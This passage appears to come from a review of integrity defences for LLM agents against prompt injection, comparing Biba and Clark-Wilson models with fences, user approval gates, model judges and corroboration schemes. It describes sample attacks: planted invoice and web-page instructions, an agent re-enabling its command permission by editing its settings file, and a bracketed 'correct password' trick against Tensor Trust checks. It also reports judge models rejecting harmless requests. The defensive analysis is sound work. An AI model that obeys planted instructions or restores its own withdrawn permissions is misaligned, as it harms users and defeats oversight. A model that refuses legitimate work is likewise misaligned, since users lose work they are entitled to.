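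Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, analyses this attack alongside attacks on enclaves, protected areas of a processor that run sensitive code. The method compares a real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. Let TE(r) be the ordered list of trusted inputs and external actions in a run r. Roughly, the real agent has relative integrity if, for every run r whose actions an attacker can change, the reference agent has a run r′ with

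TE(r′) = TE(r).

The reference agent may read different untrusted content in r′. An invoice containing an instruction to change the payee passes this test, because the reference agent would send the same payment if the invoice simply named the attacker as payee. An invoice containing an instruction to make an extra payment fails, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. Relative integrity therefore permits false data that Biba's theorems would keep out, and focuses on preventing actions that the plan never included.

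The Copilot attack fails the test because the reference agent never runs the command. One remedy is a fence, which withdraws every tool that planted text might call, at or before the first untrusted read. Dongol proves that a fence works if it meets three conditions:

- an untrusted read puts the monitor into a state where it denies those tools;
- a denied request doesn't change that state;
- only a fresh session ends it.

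To meet the last condition, the fence must block changes to the settings file as well as withdraw permission to run commands. Otherwise, the agent could restore that permission by editing the file. The fence must also turn off automatic approval, in case the agent's plan turned it on before the untrusted read.

In Biba's terms, the settings file's label was too low. The file determined what the agent could do, so it should have been at the trusted level, where axiom A3.2 would have stopped a demoted agent from writing to it. Microsoft's later changes to Visual Studio Code move in this direction. The agent now asks before editing the project's settings files, and the user has to turn on automatic approval of terminal commands in the chat panel.

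Like demotion, a fence stops legitimate work, such as paying a genuine bill that the agent has just read. Dongol finds that a list of approved payees blocks far less, although an attacker could still cause a second payment to someone on the list. A computer has checked the proofs, but they apply to simplified models of the products and assume that the agent fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted.

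### What can regain trust

Low-water-mark has no rule for raising a level, so any recovery must come from outside the policy. Agent designers have used four methods, which restore trust to different things:

| Method | What regains trust | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | the agent | nobody, because the untrusted text stays behind |
| User approval | a value, a note or a single action | the user |
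| Certified procedure | data that passes a check | whoever certified the procedure |
| Corroboration | a value | independent trusted sources |

The last three are forms of endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat less trusted data as more trusted. Each can fail if the person who decides does not examine the data, or if a false input causes the check to give the wrong result.

### A fresh context

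Starting a new context is the agent's equivalent of Biba's "reinitializing the subject". This works only if none of the old text carries over. Dongol compares two agents that process untrusted items in a loop. One gets its tools back at the start of each round but keeps its old context, so an instruction from the previous round can make it use the restored tools. The other starts a fresh session each round, and the attack fails.

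Starting an agent with a fresh context requires no approval and no judgement about the text, so a careless user or a misled checker cannot undermine the reset. But, like Biba's restarted program, the new agent loses the old one's findings. It is demoted again if it reads the old one's notes, so the reset achieves nothing if the harness loads them automatically. Resets therefore suit a series of unrelated jobs, such as sorting separate emails, better than one long job.

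### Approval by the user

The effect of an approval depends on what the user approves. Dongol models an agent that asks whether it may use the mail tool once. The user agrees, expecting it to reply to a colleague, but a planted instruction makes the agent use the permission to send a different message first. Approving the exact message prevents this, because the monitor then denies any other call.

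Louck's system, TMA-NM, ties the user's permission to the tool, the value, the amount, a one-time number and the time. The agent can use the permission only once, and changing the payee after the user agrees voids it. Approving a whole note in ClawMMU grants much more, because every value in the note gains authority.

If the user approves without reading, the design can only limit the damage. One careless approval allows one bad payment under TMA-NM, but approving a whole note may allow any number of later actions that rely on it.

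### PerMIT's confirmation gate

PerMIT applies the dual-LLM pattern to memory and adds a confirmation gate. A quarantined reader searches untrusted memory and gives the protected model, which plans the work, only a handle like Willison's VAR1. When the protected model passes a handle to a sensitive tool, the gate shows the exact text the handle stands for, the source of that text and the user's original instruction.

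Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a web page about a dentist, which also contains an instruction to forward the user's saved files. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a relative. The user typed the relative's address, so it passes without a check. The body of the email is a handle, so the gate shows the user the text that the reader picked out. The user can accept the text if it is the telephone number or reject it if it is the planted instruction.

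When data is accepted, PerMIT creates a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted, so it doesn't raise any existing label. The agent may reuse the copy with the same tool in any later task without asking again, so an account number approved for one deposit would remain usable for other payments. The protected model can also read the copy, so a careless approval can let a planted instruction into its context.

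Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of the gate and have checked the single-user proofs by computer. First, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved in exactly that form for that tool. The other property compares two runs, r₁ and r₂, that start alike and receive the same typed input but may have entirely different untrusted memory. If D(r) is everything the gate and other displays show in run r, including the decisions, and B(r) is the protected model's behaviour, then

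D(r₁) = D(r₂) ⇒ B(r₁) = B(r₂).

Hidden text can therefore affect the model only through something on display. The proofs treat the user's acceptance as authorisation, but do not show that the approved text is true or safe.

The experiment included a gate that accepted every request, to imitate a user who approves everything. On Trojan Hippo, attacks then succeeded 10% of the time with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. These low rates are little evidence that careless approval is safe, because the quarantined reader often returned clean text or refused the attack, so in many cases nothing harmful reached the gate. An attacker who learned how to get a payload past the reader could succeed much more often.

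### Letting another model decide

A language model can judge requests at the gate in the user's place. In the same tests, no attack succeeded when the judge was the agent's own model or either of two small Qwen models. But few attacks had succeeded even when the gate accepted every request, so the judges had little to block. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet searched for payloads that these judges would wrongly accept.

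The judges also rejected harmless requests. Across the four main models, the rejection rate was 9% to 14% with self-checking, 17% to 26% with the smaller Qwen model as judge, and 8% to 32% with the larger one. Kimi K2.5's utility score, a harmonic mean over seven kinds of task, fell the most, from 89.7 with an ideal judge to 50.3 with the larger Qwen model.

Results from Tensor Trust, a game in which players guard accounts with prompts, show how badly a model can fail as a checker. Each prompt gives the model a secret access code and tells it to admit anyone who supplies that code. Dongol found 43 accounts, using 36 different codes, that admitted a player who typed the words "correct password" in square brackets. These accounts show that one message can defeat many separately written checks, but not how common the weakness is, because Dongol selected accounts on which the trick worked.

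The remedy is to let the model extract the code from a message and have ordinary software compare it with the correct code. The model may still extract the wrong text, but it can't make the software accept text that doesn't match.

### Certified procedures

Clark and Wilson had proposed something similar for business records in 1987. Companies must act on order forms and invoices from outsiders, so a policy that never lets untrusted data become trusted is of little use to them. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, users may change trusted data only through approved programs called transformation procedures. Someone must certify that each procedure takes the data from one valid state to another. A procedure that receives untrusted input must either validate or reject it, and may not leave a half-finished change behind.

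Other rules cover people. The system authenticates each user, logs every operation and lets only a security officer change who may run what. It also separates duties. In NIST's purchasing example, different people request the goods, issue the order, receive the delivery and authorise payment. A programmer who writes the system may not use it in production.

Clark and Wilson argued that a lattice of levels could not express such a policy. Biba's rules compare a subject with an object, whereas Clark and Wilson's authorise a user to run a particular program on a particular set of data. Even a fully trusted purchasing clerk should not edit the accounts with a text editor. Changing the clerk's level cannot express this restriction, because the permission depends on which program the clerk uses. Separation of duties is similarly difficult to express, since four equally trusted employees must have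 different powers.

A workshop of 38 specialists discussed the proposal later that year. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, who summarised it for NIST, reported that the participants came to see the two approaches as generally compatible. The US Defense Department's security criteria, known as the Orange Book, dealt with the operating system, while Clark and Wilson mostly dealt with the applications running on it. Parker and Neumann also considered the three-part authorisation "not incompatible" with a lattice, because a lattice does not specify what counts as a subject. A system could treat a clerk running the payment program as a different subject from the same clerk running a text editor.

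The disagreement continued in the workshop report, which includes Theodore Lee's proposal to enforce commercial security with mandatory integrity labels and Earl Boebert and Richard Kain's proposal for an alternative to hierarchical integrity policies.

The replies are persuasive about enforcement, since labels can control who runs which program on which data, but labels can't establish that a program's checks are adequate. A transformation procedure that turns an invoice into a trusted record uses the same privilege that Biba's ring policy gives every subject. Clark and Wilson improved on this by confining the privilege to a few named procedures that someone has examined for the purpose.

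For the hotel deposit, a procedure could accept the account number from the note only if it matched the hotel's entry in a trusted supplier list. The user would not need to approve each payment, so a habit of clicking through approvals would do no harm. A careless reviewer could still certify the procedure without examining it, and that mistake would affect every later payment. ClawMMU has a similar weakness because people must review which arguments of each tool need checking. Hu and colleagues regard an argument wrongly marked as safe as the main remaining risk.

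The procedure could still accept a forgery that passed its tests. For example, if an attacker had already changed the supplier list, the false account would match it. Clark and Wilson required separate procedures to verify that trusted data agrees with the real world. Biba's policies assume that this has been checked.

### Corroboration by independent sources

TMA-NM automates a check against trusted records. It labels each memory by the channel it arrived through, and anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, no matter how the agent rewords it. The agent may act on a value from such a memory only if at least two independent trusted sources support that value or the user authorises the exact action. For a change of bank details, the sources might be an internal register and a confirmation from the bank. Ten web pages repeating the same number would not be enough, because web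 pages are untrusted.

Louck compared this rule with reconstructions of other defences on eight models. Laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored the content of memories and 47% against one that traced how the agent had derived them. None succeeded against TMA-NM in 192 attempts at each of three kinds of laundering. Attacks also succeeded 68% of the time against a system modelled on CaMeL and FIDES, but Louck's version assumed that stored memory was clean, so the result shows the danger of leaving memory unlabelled, not a flaw in the rules CaMeL and FIDES apply within a single session.

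In another test, removing corroboration reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96% to 77%, while attacks remained at zero. But corroboration can help only when trusted sources already have the answer. Two registers may confirm a supplier's bank account, but there may be no trusted source to confirm tonight's price at a small hotel. TMA-NM then asks the user, who may approve the price carelessly.

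A false value can also get past both sources if they are not independent. Suppose each trusted register is wrong about an account 1% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about 0.01% of the time, and wrong in the same way even less often. But if both copy the account from the same form, which the attacker filled in, the second register adds no protection. Louck assumes that the system labels every channel correctly and can tell which sources are independent. The computer-checked results depend on this assumption and cover a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extends these results to larger systems partly by hand.

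PerMIT uses a different kind of corroboration, in which users' approvals accumulate. Once enough people or agents have approved a shared item for a tool, others may use it without checking. In the main configuration this takes ten approvals, of which the analysis allows an attacker to supply two. If each honest reviewer has a chance q of catching a poisoned item, the chance that the other eight all accept it is at most

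(1 − q)⁸.

For q = 60%, this is about 0.07%. A panel that settles disputed items raises the overall limit to 0.9%. But if reviewers barely look and q is 10%, the eight approvals alone leave a limit of 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%, and if nobody reads anything, the approvals provide no protection.

Reviewers who make the same mistakes also weaken the scheme. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlated errors made it easier for poisoned items to gain approval, and they recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. In their live trial, each community of up to 90 agents used a single family of models for all its work. None of the 12 planted items gained general approval, but that is a small sample, and nobody had adapted the items to target a weakness that all the reviewers shared.
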